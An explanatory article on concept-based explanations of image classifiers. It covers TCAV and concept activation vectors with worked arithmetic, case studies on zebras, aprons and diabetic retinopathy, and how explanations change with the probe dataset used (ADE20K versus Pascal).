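# Testing an image classifier with human concepts: choosing the concepts, labelling the data and measuring sensitivity

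## What a concept-based explanation is and how one is made

A concept-based explanation explains a trained model's prediction in terms of concepts, which are properties that a person can name and recognise in the input. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, give the example of wheels, whose presence may help to explain why a model classifies a picture as a vehicle. Other concepts include stripes, a bone spur in an X-ray, the colour of a bird's wing, and more diffuse properties such as night-time lighting. Formally, Kůr and colleagues treat a concept as a function that gives every input a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means that the property is absent, 1 means that it is present, and values in between mean that it is present to some degree.

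That definition concerns only pictures, so whether a photograph contains wheels doesn't depend on what a neural network computes from it. The hard part of the explanation is linking the concept to that computation. Understanding how researchers do this requires a rough idea of what happens inside an image classifier.

### From pixels to logits

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list of classes, such as "bicycle" or "bus". It receives the picture as a grid of numbers. A colour photograph has three numbers per pixel, so one of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. A convolutional neural network, a common type of image classifier, passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the previous layer's output, using weights the network learned from labelled pictures. Early layers detect simple features such as edges, and later layers detect more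 complex ones such as car headlights, according to *CNN Explainer* (2020), an interactive introduction to these networks.

A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for one picture. For example, a layer with 14 by 14 positions and 512 numbers at each produces 100,352 activations. Listed in a row, they form a vector, or a point in a space of 100,352 dimensions. Concept methods mostly work in this space, where two photographs of striped things may lie in the same region even if they have hardly a pixel in common.

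In its final stage, the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. If the logits for bicycle, car and bus are 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities are 87, 12 and 2 percent after rounding. If only the car logit then drops to 0, the probability of "bicycle" rises to 96 percent, although the evidence for a bicycle has not changed. This coupling between classes is a reason to measure a concept's influence on the logit rather than on the probability.

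Any layer splits the classifier into a front part, which turns a picture into activations, and a back part, which turns those activations into logits. An analyst can therefore feed in a new picture and read off the activations, or alter the activations and run only the back part.

### What a heatmap leaves open

The more familiar way to explain a classifier's output is a heatmap, also called a saliency map. A common method takes one picture and one class, computes the rate at which the class logit changes as each pixel changes, and colours the pixels by that rate. The logit depends most on the bright areas. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, acknowledges that such a map can help to show which parts of a picture a classifier ignores, but it does not show how the classifier uses the other parts.

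Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, call these the "where" and the "what" questions. One of their pictures shows a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The heatmap is brightest at the bird's head, around its black eye and a red stripe, but it would look the same whether the stripe's colour, its shape or both mattered. The same problem arises when a classifier estimates age from faces. Large round irises and wrinkled eyelids point to very different ages but sit in the same place, so a viewer who sees a bright patch over the eyes has to guess which feature mattered.

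Rudin compares two maps for the same photograph of a dog, one offered as evidence that the dog is a Siberian husky and the other as evidence that it is a transverse flute. The two maps look essentially alike. Rudin argues that this is because such maps tend to highlight edges, which are in the same place whichever class is being explained.

A heatmap can be an accurate record of how the score depends on each pixel and still be of little use, because people do not reason in pixels. There are also separate doubts about accuracy. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that different heatmap methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. Concept methods change the unit of explanation from pixels to concepts. They describe how the bicycle logit depends on wheels, rather than how it depends on the pixel in row 80,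 column 112.

### The three steps, with a bicycle classifier

Take a classifier trained on street photographs, with "bicycle" among its classes, and an analyst who wants to know what drives the bicycle score.

The analyst first chooses a concept set, the list of concepts to test, based on knowledge of the task and any suspicions about the model. For a bicycle classifier, the list might be wheel, handlebar, rider, road and car. "Car" is included because cars and bicycles often appear together in street photographs, so the classifier may have learned to use cars as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but that nobody meant the model to rely on. The explanation covers only the listed concepts, so if the classifier responds to bicycle racks and "bicycle rack" is not on the list, the explanation will not show it. In the textbook chapter *Detecting Concepts*, Li advises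 keeping concepts distinct and well defined, and warns that something as abstract as "happiness" takes more data to pin down.

The analyst next turns the list of concepts and a pool of pictures into a probe dataset, in which each picture has a label for each concept. For "car", the positive examples show a car, and the negative examples either show none or are picked at random. The labels can come from people, an existing annotated collection, or a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text together. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, count it as an advantage that the pictures need not come from the classifier's training data, since anyone can then test a concept that the classifier's builders never thought of. In the test, however, "car" means whatever the positive examples share and the negative ones lack. If the car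 photographs all happen to show asphalt and the others mostly show grass, the analyst is also testing asphalt, perhaps without knowing it.

The last step is the sensitivity test, which uses the unchanged trained classifier, a chosen layer, the probe dataset and a set of bicycle photographs to produce a number for each concept. In the version by Kim and colleagues, the analyst runs the positive and negative examples through the network up to the chosen layer and collects their activations. The analyst then fits a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. This gives a direction in activation space from "no car" towards "car", called the concept activation vector (CAV). For each bicycle photograph, the analyst computes the concept sensitivity, which is the rate at which the bicycle logit changes as the activations move along that direction. A positive value means that a small move towards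 "car" raises the bicycle score, and a negative value means that it lowers the score. The sensitivity can be computed even if the photograph doesn't contain a car.

### Decodable, responsive, causal

Discussions of concept methods often run together three questions about a concept. Each calls for a different experiment, and the answers can disagree.

A concept is decodable from a layer if a simple classifier, called a probe, can read it from the layer's activations. Researchers train the probe on the activations of some labelled examples and check its accuracy on others. If the probe can tell car photographs from the rest, the layer carries information that goes along with cars, but the bicycle score may not depend on that information. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, explains that the probe is trained separately from the model, and that the model's original task plays no further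 part once the activations have been collected. The test runs only the front part of the network, so it can hardly reveal what the back part does. Barez and colleagues add that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. They also warn against reading too much into a probe that fails, because the information may be present in a form too complicated for a simple probe to extract.

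The sensitivity test is the usual way to check whether the model's output responds to the concept, and it does run the back part of the network. According to Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, the accuracy of the classifier behind the CAV shows whether the network encodes a concept, and the sensitivity scores show whether the network uses it for its prediction. "Uses" is a strong word, and Barez and colleagues count CAVs among the methods that in general provide no causal evidence about a concept's role in the computation. Both positions make sense if we distinguish the direction from the concept. The slope of the bicycle logit along the CAV is a fact about the network. Whether it is also a fact about cars depends on whether the direction stands for cars and nothing else, and a direction learned from photographs of cars on roads may stand for roads as well. The measurement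 also concerns only a very small step from the activations a real picture produced, while removing a whole car from a street scene is a larger change.

Most people who ask for an explanation want to know whether the output would change if the concept were different in the world and everything else stayed the same. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) define the causal concept effect as the average change in output when only the concept changes. They imagine training photographs in which cars and bicycles are strongly correlated, and a classifier that has nonetheless learned to recognise bicycles without relying on cars. Editing the cars out of the bicycle pictures would hardly change the bicycle score, yet the correlation in the data could lead many explanation methods to identify "car" as a reason for the label. Cars might well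 be decodable, and the sensitivity might be positive, even though removing the cars would have almost no effect.

The editing experiment comes closest to settling whether a classifier depends on a concept, but it is the hardest to carry out. Cutting a car out of a photograph is feasible. Goyal and colleagues observe that testing whether a "doctor" classifier depends on the doctor being a man would ideally require swapping each male doctor for a woman in the same clothes and position. Some concepts cannot be changed alone even in principle, for example when two are mutually exclusive. These tests concern only the classifier's output and do not show whether the classifier is right about the world. Swelling may accompany arthritis of the knee so regularly that a model does well to rely on it, even though making a knee swell would not cause arthritis.

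### One prediction or a whole class

An explanation can cover a single prediction (a local explanation) or a model's treatment of a whole class (a global one). Heatmaps are local. Kim and colleagues give a hypothetical example of heatmaps for two cat pictures, with the ears brighter in one than in the other. To judge how much ears matter for the class "cat", someone would have to go through the pictures one at a time and form an impression. A concept sensitivity also belongs to one picture, but sensitivities are easy to combine across pictures because "ears" means the same thing in all of them, unlike a given pixel. Kim and colleagues combine them into a TCAV score, which is the share of a class's pictures whose sensitivity is positive.

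The kind of explanation needed depends on who is asking. A radiologist with one patient's X-ray needs to know about that X-ray, whereas a hospital deciding whether to install the system needs to know how it behaves in general. Goyal and colleagues consider global explanations more informative for decisions about deployment, but also much more vulnerable to correlated concepts, because they summarise a whole dataset, including its coincidences. An accurate summary for a class can also fail to describe a particular case. For example, wheels may matter for most bicycle photographs but not for one in which a hedge hides them.

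### Concepts named first, concepts named afterwards

The bicycle analyst wrote the list of concepts before examining the model. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024), a review, calls such methods supervised because they start from concepts that someone has already specified, for instance with labelled examples. Unsupervised methods start from the model. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) describes one of them, Automated Concept-based Explanations, which cuts pictures into patches, runs the patches through the network and looks for clusters among the resulting activations. Each cluster is a concept that has no name yet. According to Poché, Mullor and colleagues in *INTERPRETO* (2025), the usual steps in an unsupervised method are to collect activations, find recurring patterns in them, attach labels that a person can understand, and then estimate how much each pattern contributes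 to the predictions.

A search of this kind can find concepts that nobody thought to list, such as the bicycle rack. The weak point is then the label a person gives each concept. Achtibat and colleagues, who find concepts in individual channels of a network, acknowledge that names such as "red spot" and "black eyes" rest on their subjective reading of example pictures. Another viewer might label the same pictures "red stripe", or notice a shared feature that has no short name. Some methods also rebuild the layer's activations from the patterns they have found. Kůr and colleagues point out that the contributions these methods report describe the prediction made from the rebuilt activations, which may differ from the model's own prediction.

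All these methods examine a model that already exists. A concept bottleneck model is instead built to predict a set of named concepts first and then to predict the class from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes one for knee X-rays. The network estimates features such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, then computes the severity of arthritis from those estimates. A radiologist who disagrees about a bone spur can correct that value and see how the severity grade changes.

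## Stripes and zebras: the original concept test

Kim and colleagues presented their concept test, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), at a machine-learning conference in July 2018. The standard example tests whether stripes influence a classifier's recognition of zebras. Schnoor and colleagues count TCAV among the most popular and influential methods of its kind, and a good deal of later research either repeats the test on new pictures or tries to correct its flaws.

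### From striped pictures to a score

The analyst begins with pictures that show the concept, here photographs of striped things. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues found that 30 pictures per concept were enough, all from an image search engine. The negative examples are usually photographs picked at random.

As with the bicycles, the analyst records both groups' activations at a chosen layer l, written f_l(x) for a picture x, and fits a linear classifier to them. This classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and labels the picture striped if the total exceeds a threshold. The points where the total equals the threshold form a flat boundary between the two groups. The CAV, v, is the vector of length 1 that points at right angles to this boundary, towards the striped side.

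Such a boundary is easy to find. Thirty striped and thirty random photographs give 60 points, and in a layer with 100,352 activations, a flat boundary can separate almost any set of that size, however the analyst labels the points. Two batches of random photographs would therefore also yield a CAV, though it would represent no concept. The linear classifier's accuracy on pictures it has not seen is better evidence that the layer encodes stripes than the existence of a boundary, and Kim and colleagues held out some pictures to measure it.

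The striped photographs have now done their work, and the analyst turns to photographs of zebras. Let h be the function that the back part of the network computes, from the layer's activations to the zebra logit. The concept sensitivity for a zebra photograph x is

S(x) = ∇h(f_l(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h contains the rate at which the zebra logit rises as each activation rises on its own. The dot product S(x) multiplies each rate by the matching entry of v and adds the results. It equals the change in the logit per unit of distance when the activations shift very slightly along v. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is above zero.

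### The arithmetic with two neurons

Suppose that the layer has only two neurons, with activations a1 and a2, and that the back part of the network computes the zebra logit as h(a1, a2) = 2a1 − a1a2. The gradient is then (2 − a2, −a1). Let the CAV for stripes be v = (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1. Four zebra photographs give these results:

| Activations (a1, a2) | Zebra logit | Gradient | Sensitivity S |
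|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (1, −1) | 0.2 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | (2, −1) | 1.0 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | (1, −2) | −0.4 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.75 | (1.5, −0.5) | 0.9 |

For the photograph at (1, 1), the sensitivity is 1 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 0.2. Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

The score depends only on the sign of each photograph's sensitivity, not its size. The photograph with a sensitivity of 0.2 counts as much as the one with 1.0, and if the negative value were −40 instead of −0.4, the score would still be 0.75. A score of 0.75 means that a small move towards "striped" would raise the zebra logit for three quarters of the photographs, not that stripes account for three quarters of the decision. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that one could use a measure that takes size into account.

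Real networks show the same gap. Captum's *TCAV Image*, a tutorial for a software library that explains neural networks, applies the test to GoogLeNet, a widely used image classifier, using 120 pictures of stripes and 50 of zebras. At one layer, the score for stripes is 1.0 with either of two sets of random negatives. The tutorial also reports a measure of the size of the sensitivities, which falls by about half, from 2.20 with one set to 1.08 with the other, even though the score stays the same.

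Sensitivities close to zero cause a different problem. Suppose another batch of random negatives tilts the CAV by about 16 degrees, to (0.6, 0.8). The four sensitivities become −0.2, 0.4, −1.0 and 0.5, and the score drops from 0.75 to 0.5 because the first photograph's sensitivity has moved from just above zero to just below it. Schnoor and colleagues regard this as a basic flaw of the score, because a concept with little influence has sensitivities near zero, and tiny random changes in the CAV then switch photographs between counting as 1 and counting as 0. They replace this all-or-nothing count with a smooth curve that equals 0.5 at a sensitivity of zero. On the simplest version of that curve, the first photograph would count as 0.58 with the original CAV and 0.42 with the tilted one, instead of 1 and 0.

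The example also shows how local the measurement is. The first photograph has a positive sensitivity, and a step of length 0.1 along v raises its logit from 1 to about 1.015. A step of length 1 takes the activations to (1.8, 1.6) and lowers the logit to 0.72. The TCAV score reflects only the increase from a small step, even though making this photograph much more "striped" lowers its zebra score.

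### Guarding against a meaningless vector

Any two batches of pictures produce a CAV, so a score needs to be checked against chance. The natural benchmark is 0.5. If an analyst trains a CAV on two random batches and then swaps their labels, the vector reverses, every sensitivity changes sign, and a score of 0.8 becomes 0.2. Scores from random batches therefore average 0.5 over many draws, though a single score can be far from 0.5.

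Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random negatives each time. They then use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5 by more than the scatter in the scores would explain. If it does, in either direction, they accept the concept as related to the class. They halve the threshold for significance, a Bonferroni correction, to allow for testing more than one hypothesis. In a conference talk, Kim describes the test slightly differently, as comparing the concept's scores with those of random concepts.

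The test caught errors at one layer of GoogLeNet, where it removed some CAVs for "dotted" that had given high scores for zebras. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" always ranked as the most important texture for zebras.

The test is easy to pass, however, because with 500 runs even a trivial departure from 0.5 becomes significant. If the scores vary by about 0.1 from run to run, the average is accurate to within 0.005, and an average of 0.52 would pass easily. The test protects against accidents in the negative examples but not against bias in the positive ones, because only the random pictures change between runs. If most of the striped photographs show cloth, every run learns a mixture of stripes and cloth, and the scores still agree closely. The test also doesn't remove the variation between single runs, which *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) attributes to both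 the random draw and chance in training the linear classifier.

### Stripes compared with dots

A linear classifier that separates striped textures from random photographs of street scenes and pets may learn "texture" as much as "striped", and it would then give dots a high score too. Kim and colleagues expected this sort of overlap. Their example is brown hair and black hair, whose CAVs point in fairly similar directions because the concepts have so much in common.

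They address this with the relative CAV, which uses other concepts as the negative set. To test stripes, they propose training the linear classifier to separate striped pictures from a pool of dotted and meshed ones. Features shared by all the textures no longer help to tell the groups apart, so the vector should reflect what is special about stripes. The Captum tutorial tests stripes, zigzags and dots against one another on the same zebras, and stripes score far higher than the other two at all three layers.

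A relative score measures sensitivity to one concept compared with others, not to that concept alone. With exactly two concepts, the vector for dots against stripes points in the opposite direction to the vector for stripes against dots. If (0.8, 0.6) in the two-neuron example pointed from dots to stripes, the scores would be 0.75 for stripes and 0.25 for dots, and either score could be calculated from the other. A high score for stripes could mean that stripes raise the zebra logit, that dots lower it, or both. Many of the published results for GoogLeNet and its successor Inception V3 are relative scores, so they depend on which other concepts were in the comparison.

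### Looking at what the vector has picked up

Kim and colleagues suggest a way to check whether the CAV represents the intended concept before trusting a score. An analyst takes pictures that were not used to train the CAV and sorts them by the cosine similarity between their activations and the CAV. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes using a CAV for "CEO", and the top three were all pinstripes, presumably because the photographs of chief executives contained suits and ties. When they sorted pictures of neckties using a CAV for "model women", the top three all showed women wearing neckties. These results are reassuring, but the first also shows that a CAV picks up whatever its examples have in common, since the "CEO" CAV partly represents business suits. They recommend sorting as a way to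 find biases in the pictures used to train a CAV.

Similarity to the CAV and sensitivity along it are different quantities. In the two-neuron example, the photograph at (1, 0) has the lowest similarity to the "striped" vector, 0.80 against 0.98 or more for the others, but the highest sensitivity. Sorting pictures by similarity shows how strongly each one expresses the vector, but not how much the zebra logit would change if the picture's activations moved slightly along it.

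As another visual check, Kim and colleagues started from a random image and adjusted it by computer until its activations pointed as strongly as possible along the CAV. For "knitted texture", "corgi" and "Siberian husky", they found recognisable traces of each concept in the resulting images.

In both checks, the viewer is looking for the expected concept and will easily find buildings in a set of building photographs. Pictures that lack the concept but that the linear classifier accepts anyway may be more revealing. *Probing the Probes* (2025) collects such mistakes. Those for "building" suggest that the vector responds to sky, and those for "car" contain roads and buildings, which sorting pictures of real cars would not have revealed.

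### Fire engines, dumbbells and aprons

Kim and colleagues then applied the test to GoogLeNet and Inception V3. They tried colours, textures, objects, gender and race, none of which were classes the networks had learned to recognise. They took the pictures from existing collections or a search engine.

Several results were unsurprising. Red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. These findings show that the method can recover obvious associations, which is a reasonable first test. They are weaker evidence that the scores are accurate, because nobody knew independently how much GoogLeNet relied on stripes, and readers would have believed almost any high score.

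The result for dumbbells is a little stronger because a different kind of experiment, with different weaknesses, pointed to the same shortcut. In 2015, researchers generated a picture to excite a dumbbell neuron as strongly as possible, and it showed an arm holding the weight. The network had apparently learned to associate dumbbells with arms. Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures for each of several concepts, and "arms" scored higher for the dumbbell class than the other concepts.

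The concept "female" was highly relevant to aprons, although the networks had never received labels for gender. The test also linked ping-pong balls to a particular race, as a 2017 study had suggested after looking at examples. These findings make the method attractive for auditing, but the apron result shows only that the apron logit rises along a vector learned from pictures of women. Whether the logit would drop if a man wore the same apron in the same kitchen depends on what else the vector picked up from concepts that appear with women in the photographs.

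The test can also show roughly where in the network a concept matters. The signal for race grew stronger towards the last layers, while stripes already influenced the zebra score in earlier ones. Kim and colleagues compared these results with the accuracy of the linear classifiers, which measures only whether a concept can be decoded. Colours were easy to decode throughout the network, while objects and people became easier to decode in later layers.

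In a small experiment in the paper's appendix, Kim and colleagues altered an image of random noise and a photograph without a zebra until the network classified both as zebras with at least 99 percent confidence. The pattern of concept scores for these images differed from the pattern for images of real zebras. The researchers suggest that an unusual pattern might help flag such altered images, but concede that this may not be enough for a defence against them.

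### Captions with a known answer

Checking whether the scores are right requires a classifier whose reliance on a concept is known, so Kim and colleagues built some. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption into each one, such as the word "cab" along the bottom of a picture of a cab. They then replaced some of the captions with random words such as "rabbit". With no replacements, the caption always identified the class, and with 30 percent replaced, it did so in about seven pictures out of ten. They trained four networks, each with a different share of replaced captions, up to 100 percent.

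A network could learn to classify these pictures from the object, the caption or both. To find out which, Kim and colleagues tested each network on pictures without captions. If its accuracy stayed high, the network must have learned to recognise the object, whereas a sharp fall meant it had presumably depended on the caption.

They then computed TCAV scores for two concepts. The image concept came from photographs of the class, and the caption concept came from pictures in which they kept the caption and shuffled all the other pixels.

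For cabs, all four networks did well without captions, and the image concept had a high score in all four. For cucumbers, some networks relied on the caption and others on the object. Networks trained with less reliable captions were more accurate without captions and had higher scores for the image concept. The scores matched the networks' behaviour, which is the best evidence in the paper that TCAV measures what a network relies on.

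Kim and colleagues call their ground truth approximate, with good reason. Accuracy without captions shows whether a network can classify images from the object alone, but not what it does when a caption is present. A network that has learned both cues might still rely on the caption whenever there is one. The concepts were also unusually easy. An image concept made from photographs of cabs is almost the same as the class "cab", so a high score is less impressive than it would be for stripes. The object and caption also occupy separate parts of the picture, so an analyst can remove or shuffle them independently, which is possible for few real concepts.

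### Whether people can read the answer from a heatmap

Kim and colleagues also used the caption networks to test heatmaps. They recruited 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed them maps for the network with entirely reliable captions or the one with entirely random captions. Each person did six tasks, covering three classes and two types of map. In each task, they saw four pictures with their maps, rated the importance of the object and of the caption on a ten-point scale, and said how confident they were.

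People using the maps correctly identified the more important concept 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference in importance between object and caption or picked the wrong one. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever one type of map led people to the right answer, the other did not.

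Heatmaps did poorly in this study, at least when paid online workers viewed four pictures at a time. The study doesn't quite show that TCAV works better for people, because no participant saw a TCAV score. Kim and colleagues compared the conclusions people drew from heatmaps with the output of a formula, and people can misread scores too.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly, Kim and a fourth researcher compared the methods. They planted shortcuts in training data, for instance by pasting a hospital's tag onto every hand X-ray from children in the "pre-puberty" group. For a more direct ground truth than the caption experiment had, they added the tag to X-rays that the model had placed in other groups and counted how often its prediction switched to "pre-puberty". They counted a model as relying on the shortcut only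 if its prediction switched more than 85 percent of the time.

TCAV detected the tag and a planted pattern of stripes when the analyst specifically tested for them. It missed a blurred background even when the analyst tested for blur. If the analyst tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the tag-reading model's scores looked much like those of a sound model, so they would not have led the analyst to look for tags.

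Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend deploying dog-breed classifiers, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Among people who had been warned about possible shortcuts, the faulty model's median rating was 2 from those shown TCAV scores, 3 from those shown heatmaps and 4 from those given no explanation. Without the warning, the TCAV group's median rating was also 3. So TCAV was the only method that led people to reject a bad model, and only when they had been warned about shortcuts. In the talk, Kim had described the method as giving the importance of a concept "if and only if your network learned about it". The undetected blur is hard to reconcile with that claim.

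### Grading damage to the retina

The last application in the original paper concerns diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes and can lead to blindness if untreated. Doctors grade it from photographs of the back of the eye, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (proliferative, the most severe). The grade depends on specific findings. Microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels, are typical of level 1, and other findings appear alongside them at higher levels.

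Kim and colleagues tested a model that predicts this grade and went through the results with a doctor. At level 4, where the model was accurate, the findings that doctors use had high scores, and a finding that they don't use had a low one. At level 1, the scores were high for microaneurysms, as they should be, but also for HMA, the paper's abbreviation for a finding more typical of level 2. The model was known to grade many level 1 eyes as level 2, and Kim and colleagues considered the HMA score consistent with this error. The doctor wanted the model to give HMA less weight at level 1.

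*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) describes the model that the concept test cites. Of 125 photographs that retina specialists had agreed to call mild (level 1), the model graded most, 74, as moderate (level 2) and 43 as mild. It rarely made the opposite mistake, grading 3 of 144 moderate cases as mild.

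It is less clear that HMA explains the error. Krause and colleagues attribute the overgrading to a deliberate choice. Their system checks the grades from the most severe downwards and assigns the first whose probability exceeds a threshold, and they set the thresholds to miss as few serious cases as possible. A photograph can therefore be graded "moderate" even though the network gives "mild" a higher probability. Errors that arise at this stage are outside the part of the model that TCAV examines.

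The direction of the effect is also puzzling. A high HMA score at level 1 means that a small move towards HMA raises the level 1 logit. Taken alone, that would make the model more likely to predict level 1, but its error was predicting level 2 too often. To connect HMA with that error, one would have to show that HMA raises the level 2 logit more than the level 1 logit, and the score can't show this because it doesn't measure the size of the effect.

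The labels are also in doubt. Krause and colleagues found that specialists often disagreed over whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a small haemorrhage. If there are no other findings, that choice decides whether the grade is mild or moderate. When experts can't reliably separate two findings, a vector trained on photographs of one is likely to partly represent the other. The match between the scores and the grading error is a useful lead for debugging the model. The obvious next step would have been to alter the finding in the photographs and see whether the grades changed.

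In a later study, *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, Storås and Sundgaard (2024) applied TCAV to a different model for the same task and chose the examples more carefully. For each finding, they used 45 photographs with it and 45 without. They balanced the two groups for the presence of other findings, so that a vector for microaneurysms would be less likely to also pick up haemorrhages. They repeated the test with 20 different negative sets. Microaneurysms now ranked highest at level 1, in line with the medical criteria.

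At level 2, the top concept was a type of abnormal small vessel that doctors associate mainly with level 3. Storås and Sundgaard went back to the photographs and found that several of the level 2 eyes did have these vessels, so the result no longer looked like another case of a model contradicting medical knowledge.

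## A scene classifier explained with two different labelled datasets

Balancing the examples, as in the retina study, requires a label for every finding in every photograph. Few analysts have the resources to produce these labels, so most take them from an existing collection. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how much an explanation depends on that collection. They explained the same scene classifier using two sets of labelled pictures, and the explanations often differed.

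### Broden and its labels

Both sets belong to Broden, the "Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset", which Ramaswamy and colleagues describe as the most commonly used probe dataset. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues assembled it from everyday scenes in ADE20K, photographs with labelled objects and parts in Pascal, materials in OpenSurfaces, and textures in the Describable Textures Dataset. A program then gave each pixel one of eleven common colour names. According to *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling* (2019), Broden has over 60,000 pictures.

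| Category | Concepts | Average pictures per concept | A label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | the whole picture |
| Object | 584 | 491 | pixels |
| Part | 234 | 854 | pixels |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | pixels |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | the whole picture |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | pixels |

These categories add up to 1,376 concepts, but *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) gives the total as 1,197, presumably because a word such as "door" can name both an object and a part. To combine the sources, the researchers merged synonyms and ignored position, so a black pixel that Pascal labels "left front cat leg" is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". They left out any concept with fewer than ten pictures.

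Training a CAV only requires pictures with the concept and pictures without it, so labels for whole pictures are enough. Pixel labels also show where the concept is, so an analyst can check whether a neuron responds to a dog or to the sofa beneath it. Dense labels, which cover everything in a picture, make the negative examples more reliable, because a picture without a "dog" label is less likely to contain a dog than it would be with sparse labels.

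Even careful labelling can be inconsistent or incomplete. In *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2016) relied on one expert annotator, who outlined an average of 29 segments per picture. Six months later, the annotator relabelled 61 of the pictures and gave 82.4 percent of the pixels the same label as before. One region was labelled "snow" in one round and "ground" in the other. Two outside annotators who labelled 20 of the pictures differed from the expert on 58.5 and 75 percent of the pixels. Most of the better annotator's difference came from leaving out objects. The researchers also note that Pascal's scenes mostly centre on 20 classes of object, while ADE20K covers a much wider range of scenes.

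### Different concepts for the same scene

The classifier is a ResNet18, a fairly small convolutional network trained to sort photographs into the 365 scene classes of the Places365 dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept this network fixed and changed only the probe dataset, using either 19,733 pictures from ADE20K or 10,103 from Pascal.

Their simplest method doesn't look inside the network at all. It fits a logistic regression that predicts the network's output from the human concept labels, so each concept gets a coefficient for each scene. One explanation of a "bedroom" prediction starts with +4.2 for bed, −1.5 for coffee table and +1.3 for sky. A penalty on the coefficients sets many of them to zero, which keeps the list short. These are the top concepts for five of the ten scenes that the researchers picked at random:

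| Scene | With ADE20K | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | mic, book, paper |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Car showroom | car, light, trade name, floor, wall | car, stage, grandstand, baby buggy, ground |

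The same concept comes first with both datasets in five of the ten scenes, including the bedroom and the car showroom, which is more agreement than the paper's summary suggests. The two lists for the hockey arena, though, are so different that they don't seem to describe the same network.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that part of the cause is each concept's base rate, the share of pictures that contain it. The base rate for dogs is 12.0 percent in Pascal and 0.5 percent in ADE20K. The researchers fitted the regressions on 60 percent of each dataset, which included roughly 730 pictures of dogs from Pascal and 60 from ADE20K. A concept that appears in so few pictures can hardly improve the predictions, so the penalty tends to remove it. "Dog" can therefore appear in the Pascal explanation of corn fields but has almost no chance of appearing in the ADE20K one, even though both explain the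 same network.

Small samples may explain as much of the disagreement as base rates do. If the network spread its predictions for the Pascal pictures evenly over 365 scenes, each scene would have about 17 pictures to fit the regression on. Two or three pictures of dogs in fields might then be enough to make "dog" a top concept. The researchers don't report refitting the regressions on different samples from one dataset, so it is hard to say how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of dataset and how much from chance.

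### Different names for the same neuron

Ramaswamy and colleagues also used Network Dissection, which names individual neurons after concepts. The analyst marks where in each picture a neuron's activation is in its top 0.5 percent, and compares the marked area with the area that people labelled as, for example, "plant". The score is the area of overlap divided by the total area the two cover. The analyst names the neuron after the concept with the highest score, if that score is above 0.04.

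Neuron 239 gets the name "pool table" with ADE20K (score 0.069) and "horse" with Pascal (score 0.171). The paper's main text gives the number of neurons that received very different names as 60 of 123, but the appendix gives 69 and lists them all, so 69 is probably right.

A neuron might respond to both pool tables and horses. To check this, the researchers scored each of the 69 neurons for both of its names, and only seven exceeded the threshold for both. Differences in the datasets' wording weaken this check. ADE20K calls a bus an "autobus", an airplane a "plane" and a train a "railroad train". For 18 of the 69 neurons, the Pascal name is "bus", "airplane" or "train", and all 18 score 0.0 for that name on ADE20K, probably because ADE20K has no concept with that name rather than because the neurons ignore these objects.

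Later work has separated the effect of the pictures from that of the labels. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, also examined a ResNet18 trained on Places365. They kept the ADE20K pictures but replaced the human outlines with outlines generated by another model. For the strongest activations, only 56 percent of the labels stayed the same. Some of the changes are trivial, such as "CD player" becoming "video player", but would count as disagreements in a comparison of names.

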